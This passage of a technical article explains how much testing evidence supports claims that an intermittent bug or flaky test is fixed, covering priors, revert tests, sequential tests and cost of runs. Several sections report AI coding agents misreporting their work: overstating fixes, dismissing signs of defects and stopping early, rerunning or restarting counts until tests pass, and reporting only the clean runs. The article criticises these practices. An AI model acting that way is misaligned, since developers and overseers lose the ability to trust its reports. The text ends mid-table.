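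"Incorrect" can also mean that the fix stopped the original failure but caused a new one. A summary of the same study, *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), says that repairs to data races can easily introduce deadlocks or expose hidden bugs. It also quotes an estimate by the software researcher Capers Jones that about 7% of all repairs contain a new defect. None of the three explanations in the example covers this outcome, and a test written for the old failure may not catch the new one.

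Yin and colleagues add that developers who had never touched the affected files made 27% of the incorrect fixes. This may matter for agents, which are often new to the files they edit, but the figure alone doesn't show how much riskier a newcomer's fix is, because the abstract doesn't give the share of correct fixes that newcomers made.

An agent's own record of past fixes would be more relevant. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain that if a method has succeeded in all n past uses, someone who began with no opinion about it should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1) / (n + 2). After three successful fixes that is 80%, and after eight it is 90%. They consider even this optimistic, because it assumes that the new problem resembles the old ones, and nobody has a convincing way to measure that resemblance.

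The formula also assumes that someone knows which past fixes succeeded. Lam and colleagues studied flaky tests at Microsoft and found that developers had fixed only four of 1,040 tests more than once. In all four cases the first fix had been inadequate. One developer had set a wait to one second longer than a timeout, which turned out to be "cutting it too fine", and later lengthened the wait.

The 99.6% success rate implied by four in 1,040 is far too optimistic. The four include only tests that developers had declared fixed at least twice, so a test that was failing again but hadn't yet had a second fix didn't count. Tests that developers had deleted counted as fixed. The fixes were also only about three months old on average, and a rare failure can easily go that long without recurring. The four cases do show that bad fixes happened, and how. Developers told Lam and colleagues that they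 could rarely reproduce the failures, so they often guessed at a fix, committed it and waited to see whether the servers reported the failure again.

### What testing can show without a strong prior

Littlewood and Strigini studied software that must almost never fail, such as aircraft controls that may cause at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They found that an observer with almost no prior opinion who sees the software run for t hours without a failure should conclude that it has a 50% chance of running another t hours without one. To reach even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first have to watch the software run for a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years.

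The same holds for separate runs. If every failure rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible at the start, then after 59 clean runs the chance that the next 59 will also be clean is 60/119, or about 50%. The agent in the running example, with its priors of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, would put that chance at 94% after the same 59 runs. The difference comes entirely from the priors.

Littlewood and Strigini conclude that, for extreme reliability, testing adds little to the confidence people already had. In one of their examples, software has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and an assessor wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. Under one set of assumptions that would justify this, the assessor must have already put that chance at 46% before the test. Most bugs don't need such extreme reliability, but claiming that a bug is completely gone means claiming a failure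 rate of zero, which is stricter than one in a billion.

They also warn that most models of how software improves during debugging assume every fix works. A model can easily allow for a fix that does nothing, but a fix that adds a new fault is harder to model because there is no limit to the damage it might do.

### Using only the beliefs the agent can defend

An agent may have good reasons to set q at 0.6 but not know how to divide the remaining 0.4. Conservative Bayesian inference addresses this problem. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method reports the least favorable result from any prior that fits them. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues helped develop this method in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (2020),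 Littlewood, Salako and colleagues point out that a statement such as "the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 with at least 80% probability" is much easier to defend than a complete probability distribution.

Suppose the agent commits only to q = 0.6. If the bug survived, its failure rate x could be anything. After n clean runs, the chance that the next m runs are also clean is at least the smallest value, over all x, of:

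[q + (1 − q)(1 − x)^(n + m)] / [q + (1 − q)(1 − x)^n]

After 59 clean runs, the chance that the next 59 will also be clean is lowest, at 87%, if a failed repair would leave a failure rate of about 1.4%. A much higher rate would probably have caused a failure already, and a much lower one would be unlikely to cause one in the next 59 runs. So the agent can put the chance at 87% or more without estimating that rate, provided that q is sound and the runs are independent.

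The worst case changes with the question. For the next 1,000 runs, the guaranteed chance falls to 66%, and the least favorable failure rate is about 0.3%. Salako and Muhammad (2025) solve the general problem, for beliefs about several ranges of failure rates, in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. They stress that a prior is conservative only relative to a particular claim, so an agent can't reuse one cautious prior for every claim.

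The method gives its weakest support to the claim users care about most, that the fix is complete. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, study the probability that software will never fail in a given environment, which corresponds here to a complete fix. If the agent assumes only q = 0.6, the least favorable prior gives the surviving bug a failure rate so close to zero that no amount of testing would reveal it. The guaranteed probability of a complete fix therefore stays at 60% however many clean runs there are.

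To get above 60%, the agent must justify one more assumption, for example that the only other possible cause is a second sleep that makes the test fail at least 0.5% of the time. The probability is then at least 67% after 59 clean runs and at least 97% after 598. The 67% is lower than the 79% in the first table because the worst case treats every failed repair as a partial fix, which is harder to detect than an edit that does nothing.

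Littlewood and colleagues found a similar problem when new software replaces old. Even an assessor who is certain the new version is no worse can't safely use the old version's estimated failure rates as a prior for it. The changes may have removed only the frequent failures, which tests would have caught, and left the rarer ones.

They also found a limit to how far passing tests can lower the estimated failure rate. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on less than 1 in 1,000 uses and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the worst-case estimate for the new system is still 1 in 1,000. It can fall further only if the assessor also gives the old system some chance of being perfect. An agent repairing a test that has already failed six times can't give the old code that chance. It has to argue directly that the new code is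 free of the bug, which requires understanding the cause.

### Five longer timeouts at Microsoft

Even with a good prior, the failures may have stopped for a reason other than the edit. Lam and colleagues studied this in five tests that developers had repaired by lengthening a wait or timeout. They ran each test 100 times with the developers' new value and 100 times with each of four lower values. The units of time differ between tests.

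| Test | Value before the fix | Value after the fix | Lowest value tried | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 600 | 206 | 73% at 225 and 82% at 206, none at 413 or above |
| 2 | 600 | 1,000 | 100 | none |
| 3 | 0 | 600 | 37 | none |
| 4 | 0 | 100 | 6 | none |
| 5 | 15 | 150 | 10 | none |

Changing the timeout had no visible effect in four of the five tests. Lam and colleagues infer that the developers had probably made educated guesses unrelated to the failures. They add that another change in the same batch of code may have fixed the tests.

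There were too few runs to support such a firm conclusion. A test that fails on 0.6% of runs, the median for one of the Microsoft projects, has about a 55% chance of passing all 100 runs at a given setting. The evidence is strongest for Test 2, which passed all 300 runs at timeouts shorter than the old one. If the short timeout had caused the failures, they should have been at least as common in those runs, so a failure rate above about 1% seems unlikely. Test 5 had only 100 runs below its old timeout, so its failure rate could be up to 3%.

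Lam and colleagues didn't rerun any of the five tests at exactly its old value. For Tests 3 and 4, that value was zero, so perhaps any wait at all was enough to stop the failures. In that case, the developers were right to add a wait but made it too long. Tests 2 to 5 never failed at any setting the researchers tried, so we can't tell from these runs whether the timeout didn't matter or the failure couldn't occur on those machines.

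### Putting the bug back

A revert test closes part of this gap. The agent removes the edit and checks, under the same conditions, whether the failure returns. The full pattern is failure with the old code, no failure with the edit, and failure again after the edit is removed.

The last step checks whether something other than the edit stopped the failures, such as a quieter machine or a repair to an outside service. Clean runs of the edited code can't rule this out. Suppose the agent in the running example thinks there is a 10% chance that conditions have changed enough that even the old code would no longer fail. It divides the remaining 90% among the three original explanations in the same proportions as before. After 59 clean runs, the probability that conditions changed rises slightly, to 13%, because clean runs are certain under that explanation.

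The agent now restores the old code and runs the test up to 59 times. If the test fails even once, the old failure can still occur under these conditions, so the probability that something other than the edit stopped it drops to zero. If all 59 runs pass, that probability rises to 75%, and the agent should stop treating its earlier clean runs as evidence for the edit and find out what else changed.

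After removing the edit, the agent should rebuild the program so that the old code is running and delete any files the edited version may have left behind. If a failure returns, the agent should compare error messages to confirm that it matches the original. Conditions can also change back by chance just as the agent removes the edit. Switching between the versions several times makes such a coincidence a less likely explanation, and an agent that alternated them from the start already has the protection a revert test gives.

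### When a revert test is affordable

The time needed depends on the old failure rate, because the agent has to rerun the old code until it fails. At 5%, that takes 20 runs on average, or about ten minutes if a run lasts 30 seconds. At 0.09%, the median for the Qiskit tests, it takes about 1,100 runs on average, or more than nine hours. For a bug that rare, the agent should first make the failure more frequent. If adding a delay makes the old code fail half the time, five runs are usually enough to see a failure.

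Undoing the edit to see whether the failure returns is also acceptable only when the failure is harmless. Doing this for a flaky test on a separate branch uses only machine time, but nobody should put a bug that corrupts customer data back into a live system.

### What a revert test cannot show

A revert test adds little to the evidence that the failure rate fell. Suppose the restored code fails in 3 of 59 runs. That brings the old code's total to 9 failures in 179 runs, compared with none in 59 for the edited code, and lowers the one-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test only from 0.087 to 0.073. An agent that wants stronger evidence of a lower rate should run the edited code more times instead.

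The revert test also can't distinguish a complete fix from a partial one. The old code fails 5% of the time in either case, so seeing the failure return doesn't change their relative odds. A longer sleep passes the test, as do print statements that hide a race. McKenney's two-line change to the Linux kernel would have passed within minutes, even though one of the two lines was wrong.

To learn which part of an edit mattered, the agent has to remove the parts one at a time, because removing the whole edit only tests them together. If the failure returns, the removed part was needed. If it doesn't, the agent needs enough clean runs to rule out a small effect.

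### Two accounts of fixing flaky tests with Claude

Two developers have described this problem after using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to repair flaky tests. In *Lessons Learned from Fixing Flaky Tests with Claude*, Warne (2026) explains that his team had started running its 1,360 tests in parallel, and a few failed on each run because they interfered with one another. Claude proposed explanations and repairs, and Warne committed the repairs without really understanding them. The failures became noticeably rarer.

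A colleague then reviewed the commits and questioned many of them. Several had sounded plausible but had no effect. Warne started over, asking Claude about each repair until he understood it. Claude was often right, but when questioned it sometimes withdrew a claim or admitted overstating one. When Warne wrote his account, just under one in ten runs of the suite still had a flaky failure.

The useless commits were hard to spot because other commits were reducing the failures. When someone commits ten repairs together and the failures drop, all ten seem to have helped. In a suite this large, the overall failure rate is also too coarse to check a single repair. If all 1,360 tests were equally flaky and failed independently, a suite that failed one run in ten would have tests that each failed only about once in 13,000 runs.

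Meissner's *AI's "overnight" solution for our flaky tests took two weeks to adopt* describes a similar experience at thoughtbot, a software consultancy. One group of tests was making 60% of the project's automated builds fail, and several developers had each spent a week on it without success. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, ran the group hundreds of times overnight and fixed the errors it found. It began with batches of five runs because the first errors appeared about 20% of the time, moved up to batches of 100 as the remaining errors became rarer, and eventually saw no errors.

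Meissner then spent two weeks working out which edits had mattered. Usually one addition per test was crucial, and Claude had often put it on the wrong line, among sleeps, longer waits and other changes that did nothing. Sometimes Meissner had Claude run the tests hundreds more times to show that something it had added made no difference. These runs were, in effect, revert tests on parts of an edit. Leaving the extra code in would have been quicker, but Meissner expected people and agents to copy it into other tests and believe it had fixed them.

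The group went back into the automated builds and caused no failures on the main branch. Meissner doesn't say how many builds that covers, but at the old failure rate of 60%, five clean builds in a row would happen only about 1% of the time. This is strong evidence that the edits worked as a whole, but it is almost no help in judging whether any single edit mattered.

Single accounts like these can show that something happens and suggest why, but they can't show how often. Both authors chose to write about an experience they found instructive, and neither counted the useful and useless edits. Warne also doesn't explain how he and his colleague determined that a commit had no effect, and people can misjudge that from reading the code, as Claude did. To get a prior from such experience, someone would have to take a large set of agents' fixes for intermittent bugs, remove each one under the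 original conditions, and count how often the failure came back.

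## Repeated fix attempts and when to stop testing

In the running example, 59 clean runs are enough for an agent that makes a single edit, but agents often try several edits and keep the first one that passes. If each useless edit has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. When one does, the agent reports it as the fix, and its test runs look exactly like those of a real fix.

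The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the error allowance by the number of edits. With ten edits, each gets 0.5% instead of 5%, which raises the requirement from 59 clean runs to 104. The 40% figure assumes that the edits pass or fail independently, but the correction also works for edits that tend to pass together, such as ten slightly different timeouts.

| Useless edits tried | Chance that at least one gets 59 clean runs | Clean runs per edit to keep that chance below 5% |
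|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 59 |
| 2 | 9.5% | 72 |
| 5 | 22% | 90 |
| 10 | 39% | 104 |
| 18 | 59% | 115 |
| 100 | 99% | 149 |

The stricter standard requires fewer extra runs than it seems to. A useless edit fails after about 20 runs on average, so the agent usually drops it well before run 59. Nearly all of the extra runs are the 45 added for the edit that finally passes.

An agent rarely knows in advance how many edits it will need. It can instead give the first edit half of the 5% allowance, the second edit half of what remains, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The first edit then needs 72 clean runs, the second 86 and the third 99, and each later edit needs 13 or 14 more than the one before. The tenth edit needs 194, so this scheme suits an agent that expects to succeed within the first few tries.

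### How often the accepted edit is right

Clean runs after the tenth edit are as strong evidence of a fix as the same number after the first. But an agent that has already failed nine times may be less likely to have found the right edit.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula for systems that generate many candidate answers and submit one that an imperfect check accepts. Suppose each edit has probability q of removing the bug, a useless edit passes with probability r, and a complete fix always passes. Then:

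P(an accepted edit is right) = q / (q + (1 − q) × r)

This formula doesn't include the number of edits. Trying more edits makes the agent more likely to accept one, but doesn't change the chance that an accepted edit is right. If q is 10% and the agent requires 59 clean runs, an accepted edit is right about 70% of the time, whether the agent is willing to try three edits or three hundred.

A stricter check raises that ceiling and can also produce more real fixes. If the agent can try up to ten edits and requires 59 clean runs to accept one, it accepts an edit 79% of the time and a correct edit 55% of the time. If it requires 104 clean runs, it accepts an edit only 67% of the time, but a correct edit 64% of the time. It finds more real fixes because a useless edit is less likely to pass by luck and end the search early.

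In practice, q differs from bug to bug. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) studied language models that retry programming problems until the tests pass. It found that models solve the easy problems within a few attempts. False passes are more likely on the harder problems that remain.

Suppose half of an agent's bugs are easy and half are hard, and any one edit has a 50% chance of fixing an easy bug and a 1% chance of fixing a hard one. If the first edit gets 59 clean runs, it has an 88% chance of being right. If nine edits fail and the tenth gets 59 clean runs, the tenth has only a 19% chance, because the bug is almost certainly a hard one. Requiring 104 clean runs for every edit raises the 19% to about 70%.

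According to the same study of retries, if a false pass does enough harm relative to the benefit of a correct solution, the best number of attempts is zero. After several failed guesses, an agent should usually go back to looking for the cause, since demonstrating it raises q, unlike making another guess.

### Uber's FlakyGuard

FlakyGuard, the repair tool that Li and colleagues built at Uber, makes many attempts and has a fixed rule for accepting one. It works in five steps:

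1. It runs the flaky test up to 1,000 times to reproduce the failure, with a race-detection option that adds randomness to thread scheduling. If nothing fails, it runs the whole group of tests up to 1,000 times, in case another test causes the failure. If that doesn't work either, it gives up.
2. It records which functions called which during the failing runs, and a language model selects the ones that seem relevant.
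3. The model proposes explanations and fixes. FlakyGuard can select code three times, ask for two explanations each time and try three fixes for each explanation, for a total of 18 candidate fixes.
4. It compiles each candidate and runs the test as many times as it did to reproduce the failure. Every run must pass. After any failure or timeout, it undoes the candidate and tries the next.
5. It sends the first candidate that passes to the developers for review.

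Over six months, FlakyGuard tried to fix 1,115 flaky tests and reproduced the failure in 798. It produced fixes for 380 of those, and developers accepted 197, or about 18% of the tests it started with.

The validation runs catch mistakes. Li and colleagues compared two language models and found seven tests for which one model gave a plausible but wrong explanation of the cause, and the resulting fixes failed validation. How well the rule works depends on how often the test failed before the fix. The table assumes that FlakyGuard uses all 1,000 runs and that every candidate is useless.

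| Failure rate before the fix | Chance that one useless edit passes 1,000 runs | Chance that at least one of 18 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 0.08% |
| 0.5% | 0.7% | 11% |
| 0.3% | 5% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 37% | over 99.9% |

For a test that fails on 1% of runs or more, the rule is stricter than most agents need. For a test that fails once in 1,000 runs, a useless edit passes 37% of the time, so 18 useless edits would almost surely include one that passes. FlakyGuard would reach a passing one after about three edits on average. Keeping the overall risk of accepting a useless edit at 5% across all 18 would take 5,884 clean runs per edit.

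That is close to a worst case, because it assumes a very rare failure, independent runs and a model that never finds the right repair. FlakyGuard also filters out some of the rarest failures, because it has to reproduce a failure before it attempts a fix. Kim and colleagues calculate that 1,000 runs expose a test that fails once in 1,000 runs only 63% of the time. The race-detection option may also make some failures more frequent during reproduction and validation, which would make 1,000 clean runs stronger evidence.

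Developers turned down 183 of the 380 fixes, mainly for other reasons. Many fixes didn't use the team's helper functions for tests, and others took a shortcut, such as loosening a check, when the developers wanted a more thorough repair. A few changed what the test checked, some were too long or complex, and sometimes a developer had already written a fix. We can't infer from these reasons how often developers accepted a useless edit, because a reviewer usually can't tell from reading a patch whether a rare failure will return.

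An agent that copies FlakyGuard's rule should choose the number of runs in advance. If it reruns the test only until the first failure and then validates its edit with the same number of runs, a useless edit will pass almost half the time, however rare the bug. This is because the next failure is about as likely to take more runs than the first as it is to take fewer.

### A rule for stopping early

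Setting the number of runs in advance can be wasteful. If a test fails twice in the first ten runs after an edit, there is little reason to finish the other 94. If it fails once in 59 runs, the agent may want to continue instead of rejecting an edit that helped. But an agent that keeps running the test until the results look good can mislead itself.

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, gave a rule for this, the sequential probability ratio test. The agent first chooses two failure rates to tell apart, such as the old 5% and a tolerated 0.5%. After each run it updates a ratio that compares how likely the results so far would be at 0.5% and at 5%:

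ratio = (0.995 / 0.95)^c × (0.005 / 0.05)^k

Here c is the number of clean runs and k is the number of failures. The ratio starts at 1. Each clean run multiplies it by about 1.047, and each failure divides it by 10. For error rates of 5% in both directions, the agent stops and accepts the 0.5% failure rate when the ratio reaches 0.95 / 0.05, or 19, and the 5% failure rate when the ratio falls to 1/19. Otherwise it runs the test again.

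If no run fails, the ratio reaches 19 after 64 runs. A failure divides the ratio by 10, and it takes about 50 more clean runs to make up for that.

| Failures since the edit | Clean runs needed to decide for 0.5% | When the latest failure decides for 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | – |
| 1 | 114 | never |
| 2 | 164 | after 35 or fewer clean runs |
| 3 | 213 | after 85 or fewer clean runs |

The agent can check the ratio after every run without raising the risk of error much above 5%. If the edit did nothing, the ratio averages 1 over many repetitions, however long the testing lasts. At most one useless edit in 19 can therefore ever reach a ratio of 19, since a larger share would pull the average above 1. In this example the chance is about 5%.

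The rule also saves runs. A fixed-length test with the same error limits needs 124 runs and allows up to two failures. Wald's test takes about 80 runs on average if the new rate is 0.5%, and about 50 if the old rate hasn't changed. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer runs on average in either case. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents whose behavior varies from run to run, adapts Wald's test to reduce cost.

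However, the test can only accept one of the two rates the agent gave it. After 64 clean runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still 4.6%, and showing that the rate is below 0.5% takes 598 clean runs. If an edit lowered the failure rate to 1%, twice what the user would tolerate, Wald's test would still accept 0.5% about 89% of the time. At a true rate of about 2%, the two decisions are about equally likely.

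As with a fixed number of runs, continuing after a failure makes sense only if the user would accept some failures.

The test also treats the 5% baseline as exact. If the agent uses the lower Wilson limit of 2.3% as the old rate, it needs about 160 clean runs instead of 64.

Wald's test needs the same correction for repeated edits as the simple count. For ten edits, the agent raises the upper threshold from 19 to 190, which takes 114 runs with no failures to reach. A single edit with one failure also needs 114 clean runs, because in both cases the clean runs must make up a factor of 10.

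### Rerunning until the test passes

All these calculations assume that the agent counts every run. *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (2026) describes the common practice of rerunning a failed test and accepting the result if one rerun passes, which ignores the earlier failures.

This can be a reasonable way to keep flaky tests from blocking unrelated work, but it is worthless as evidence of a fix. In the running example, an edit that had no effect on the bug would get at least one pass in two runs 99.75% of the time. Even an edit that made the test fail on 90% of runs would get a pass within ten runs about 65% of the time.

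In *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026), Ge and Zhang examined 52,610 rerun builds from open-source Java projects, excluding those that had only been waiting for approval. About 68% had a job that both passed and failed with no change to the code. More than 10,000 needed more than one rerun before the result changed, and a few needed as many as 20.

Ge and Zhang conclude that such failures shouldn't be blamed on the code change. They are probably right about most of them, since network problems were among the leading causes. But a change that introduces a race would produce the same pattern, and so would an incomplete fix for an intermittent bug. A pass on the second try shows that the failure is intermittent, which the agent in the running example already knew.

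Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that an automated system that retries until a check passes, without recording the attempts, will collect changes that passed by luck. Jarmak recommends logging each retry as a separate check of the same version of the code. A check that didn't run properly, for example because the machine ran out of memory before the test started, should count as neither a pass nor a failure, and the agent can repeat it.

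Sometimes rerunning tests can't help. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had one failing test left after an edit. It reran one group of tests 22 times and a single test 18 times without changing the code again, until it ran out of steps. A second run adds almost nothing if the failure occurs every time, but 22 runs are useful evidence about an intermittent failure, provided the agent counts them all.

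### Discarding a failure as unrelated

An agent may also decide that a failure is unrelated to the bug. Sometimes this is correct, as with the package installation errors described earlier. But the agent has an incentive to reach this conclusion, because a related failure means more work.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, found that agents often explained away signs of a defect in their own sessions. In one case, an agent running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got "not a number" where the documentation specified 0. It accepted the result because the previous release's code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. In another, Claude Fable 5.1's own type checker flagged 11 methods, which the agent judged acceptable. These defects were visible whenever the agent looked, and a failure that appears once and then vanishes is probably even easier to dismiss.

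If an agent in the running example wrongly dismisses half of the real failures, a useless edit will appear to have 59 clean runs about 22% of the time instead of 4.8%. Even one wrongly discarded failure can matter. Fisher's exact test gave a p-value of 0.087 for no failures in 59 runs, but the p-value is 0.26 if the agent discarded a 60th run that failed because of the original bug.

The agent should decide before testing which error messages count as the bug, and apply the same definition to the baseline. If it discards a failure, it should report the failure and the reason. If the cause isn't clear, it should count the failure against the edit.

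Running the old code can help show whether a problem was there before the edit, and this works well for a new kind of failure. Another agent in the study of inefficient behavior temporarily removed its changes with *git stash*, reran the failing test and found that the problem came from the environment. If the original failure comes back, seeing it in the old code too is no reason to dismiss it, because the old code has the bug that the edit was meant to fix.

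### Restarting the count

After a failure, an agent may restart its count and try again for 59 clean runs in a row. It will eventually succeed even if the edit did nothing. At a 5% failure rate, this takes about 390 runs on average, including about 20 failures, or a little over three hours at 30 seconds per run. If the agent then reports only the last 59 runs, its report will badly mislead readers about whether the bug is fixed, even though it describes those runs accurately.

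An agent should restart its count of clean runs after each new edit, because the earlier runs tested different code. Under Jarmak's rule, a pass for one version never carries over to another, however small the difference. An agent that removes its logging or tidies the code after 59 clean runs has changed the program it tested, and even deleting a print statement can affect a race condition. It should finish these changes before it starts counting.

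A new edit also counts as another attempt. Otherwise an agent could change a code comment after each failure and restart the count, which is the same as restarting it without an edit.

The agent should count and report every run since its last edit, including failures, timeouts and any runs it excluded. It can run larger batches as failures become rarer, as happened in the thoughtbot repair, but it should add up all the batches since the last edit rather than pick the best one. It should also report how many edits it tried, because 59 clean runs are weaker evidence for the tenth guess than for the first.

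## Matching the claim to the evidence and the cost of being wrong

The table below lists the four meanings of "fixed" and the least evidence that supports each. The numbers are for the running example, in which the test failed in 6 of 120 runs before the edit and the user would tolerate a failure rate of 0.5%. They assume that the runs are independent and that the agent tried only one edit.

| Claim | Least evidence | What refutes it | What the agent could honestly write |
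|---|---|---|---|
| The failure has not appeared since the edit | One clean run, with every run since the edit counted | One failure since the edit | "The test has passed all 10 runs since the edit. It used to fail about 1 run in 20, so 10 passes are weak evidence." |
| The failure is less frequent | A baseline measured under the same conditions, then 77 clean runs | Further runs that fail at about the old rate | "The test fails less often than before: 0 of 77 runs, compared with 6 of 120." |
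| The failure is rarer than 0.5% | 598 clean runs under the conditions the user cares about | A clearly higher rate, such as 7 failures in 598 runs | "On the build server, the test fails on fewer than 1 run in 200, at 95% confidence (0 failures in 598 runs)." |
| The cause is gone | A demonstrated cause, an edit that blocks every known route to it, and clean runs under conditions that make the old code fail | One failure from the same cause | "The test failed when the server took over two seconds to start. It now waits for the server, and passes with a delay that made the old version fail every time." |

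If one of the 598 runs fails, the agent should withdraw the third claim, although one failure doesn't prove it false. A failure with a different cause counts against the third claim but not the fourth. Most readers take "fixed" to mean the cause is gone, so an agent should use the word without qualification only when it has the evidence in the last row.

### How many runs are worth paying for

The table gives the runs needed for each claim, but not whether they are worth their cost. Let c be the cost of one run and L the loss if the agent wrongly says that the bug is fixed. With prior probability q that the edit worked, the expected cost of requiring n clean runs is:

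cost(n) = c × n + L × (1 − q) × (1 − p)^n

The first part is the price of the runs. The second is the expected loss from a useless edit that passes all of them. One more run adds c to the first part and takes L × (1 − q) × (1 − p)^n × p off the second, so it is worth paying for as long as the saving is larger than c. The two are equal when:

n = ln(L × (1 − q) × p / c) / −ln(1 − p)

Suppose that in the running example a run costs $0.10, a false claim costs $500 in developers' time, and q is 0.6. Then L × (1 − q) × p / c is 100 and n = ln(100) / 0.0513 ≈ 89.8, so the agent should pay for 90 runs.

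| Clean runs required | Price of the runs | Expected loss from a false claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.10 | $190.00 | $190.10 |
| 59 | $5.90 | $9.70 | $15.60 |
| 90 | $9.00 | $1.98 | $10.98 |
| 200 | $20.00 | $0.01 | $20.01 |

Rough guesses for L and q are good enough here because the exact number of runs matters little. Stopping at 59 runs costs less than $5 extra, while stopping after one costs about $180 extra. Doubling L adds only 13 or 14 runs, and the answer is 63 runs if q is 0.9 and 106 if q is 0.1.

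The formula slightly understates the number of runs because it includes the cost of all n runs, even when an early failure would end the test. *AdaStop* (2026), a method for testing neural networks, avoids this by stopping when the estimated chance that the next test will reveal a fault falls below the cost of that test divided by the value of finding a fault. In the running example, that threshold is $0.10 / $500, or 0.02%, and the agent reaches it after 100 clean runs.

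For cautious users, *AdaStop* also describes a stricter rule of stopping only when the upper end of a Wilson interval falls below the threshold. Here that would take about 19,200 clean runs and cost about $1,920, nearly four times the $500 at stake. It is so expensive because the rule doesn't count the agent's reason for making the edit as evidence that the edit worked.

Ten cents is a high price for a short test. GitHub's *Actions runner pricing* lists a two-core Linux machine at $0.006 a minute, with each job rounded up to a whole minute. If a 30-second run costs $0.006, the best number of runs rises to 145, which cost $0.87 in total. But 145 runs in a row take over an hour, and if a developer is waiting for the result, c should also include the cost of that time.

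The next table keeps q at 0.6 and c at $0.10 and changes the bug. When the nuisance test fails, someone loses a few minutes and reruns it, so L is $20. The other bug corrupts customer data, so L is $1 million.

| Bug | Failure rate | Runs worth paying for | Price | Chance that a useless edit passes them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance test | 5% | 28 | $2.80 | 24% |
| Nuisance test | 0.1% | 0 | $0 | 100% |
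| Data corruption | 5% | 238 | $23.80 | 0.0005% |
| Data corruption | 1 in a million | about 1.4 million | about $139,000 | 25% |

An edit to the nuisance test that fixes nothing still has a 24% chance of passing 28 runs in a row. That risk is acceptable because the mistake would do little harm. The agent can stop there, but it should report 28 clean runs and not call the bug fixed. For the data corruption bug, which has a 5% failure rate, the loss from a mistake is 50,000 times larger, but the agent needs fewer than nine times as many runs to account for it.

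All these figures assume that an edit either fixes the bug completely or does nothing. If a failed edit instead left a 0.5% failure rate, and a false claim still cost $500, it would be worth paying for 460 runs.

### When a severe bug is too rare to test

A failure that occurs once in a million runs can do great damage if customers run the code ten million times a day. But the testing in the last row of the table is poor value. At 30 seconds each, 1.4 million runs would take one machine about 16 months and still leave an expected loss of about $100,000. If the loss were below $250,000, the risk would still be serious, but even the first run wouldn't be worth its ten cents because it would have almost no chance of exposing the bug.

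Older models of when to release software reach similar extremes. In *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009), the best choice is not to test at all if testing is very expensive, and not to use the system if fixing faults after release is very expensive relative to the system's usefulness.

An agent usually has better options than either of these, because it can change the other numbers in the formula:

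- **Raise p.** If a delay makes the old code fail half the time, 21 clean runs with the delay are enough, at a price of $2.10. They cover only the cause that the delay provokes.
- **Raise q.** Demonstrating the cause and checking every route to it might raise q from 0.6 to 0.99. That alone cuts the expected loss from $400,000 to $10,000, before any clean runs.
- **Lower L.** Backups, a check that detects corrupted records, or a release to a few customers first would all limit the damage from a mistake.

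If none of these is possible, the agent should recommend switching off the affected feature until someone understands the bug.

### A report for the running example

Suppose the test in the running example has the same fault as the HBase test, a two-second sleep that is sometimes too short. An agent could report its repair like this:

> This failure is probably fixed. The test failed 6 of 120 runs before my edit and has passed all 90 since. It used to give the server two seconds to start, which was sometimes too short, and now it waits until the server responds. When I made the server take three seconds to start, the old test failed 10 out of 10 times with the original "server not online" message, and the new test passed 10 out of 10. When I removed both the edit and the delay, the failure came back on the 17th run. I did the 120 runs and the 90 runs on the same build server, with the full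 suite and four tests at a time. I chose both numbers in advance, counted every run and tried only this edit. The failure rate under these conditions could still be as high as 3.3% (95% upper bound). I have not tested the Windows build machines, or a server that takes more than 60 seconds to start. I suggest keeping this issue open until the build server has run the test 508 more times without this failure, and reopening it if the message later appears in any build that includes the edit.

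Compare a report that many users will recognize:

> I found the race condition behind this flaky test and fixed it. All tests are passing now.

A reader of the second report can't tell whether the agent had one clean run or 90, or whether it demonstrated the race or guessed. If the test fails again a month later, the next developer won't know whether the old bug has returned or what the agent ruled out. With the first report, a user who needs a failure rate below 0.5% can see that 90 runs aren't enough.

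"Probably" is a fair word for this evidence. With the illustrative priors given earlier for a demonstrated cause, 90 clean runs raise the probability of a complete fix from 90% to about 95%. Most of that confidence comes from the experiment with the delay, which is why the prior was so high.

### Evidence that arrives after the merge

The 508 further runs would bring the agent's total from 90 to the 598 that the user's 0.5% limit requires. If the server runs the test 120 times a day, these runs will take a little over four days at no extra cost. If it runs the test once a night, they will take 17 months. The agent should therefore state its request in runs rather than days.

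Other people's commits will change the code during this period, so the later runs don't all test the same version. They are useful for deciding whether the failure still affects anyone, and they cover machines and loads that the agent may have missed.

GitLab, which makes a platform for hosting and testing code, has a *Test Quarantine Process* for flaky tests it has temporarily removed from its automated builds. Before putting a repaired test back, an engineer must identify and fix the root cause and get more than 100 clean runs on a local machine. The engineer then watches the test for a week before closing the issue, and removes it again immediately if it fails.

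Datadog's *Flaky Management* describes a monitoring product that reruns a test 20 times by default on the commit with the fix. If every run passes, it labels the test "Fixed" once the fix reaches the main branch. *Flaky test reporter*, from the open-source cloud project Knative, describes a bot that checks the latest 10 runs and accepts a test that passed eight and skipped two.

| Rule | Chance that a useless edit passes at a 5% failure rate | At a 0.5% failure rate |
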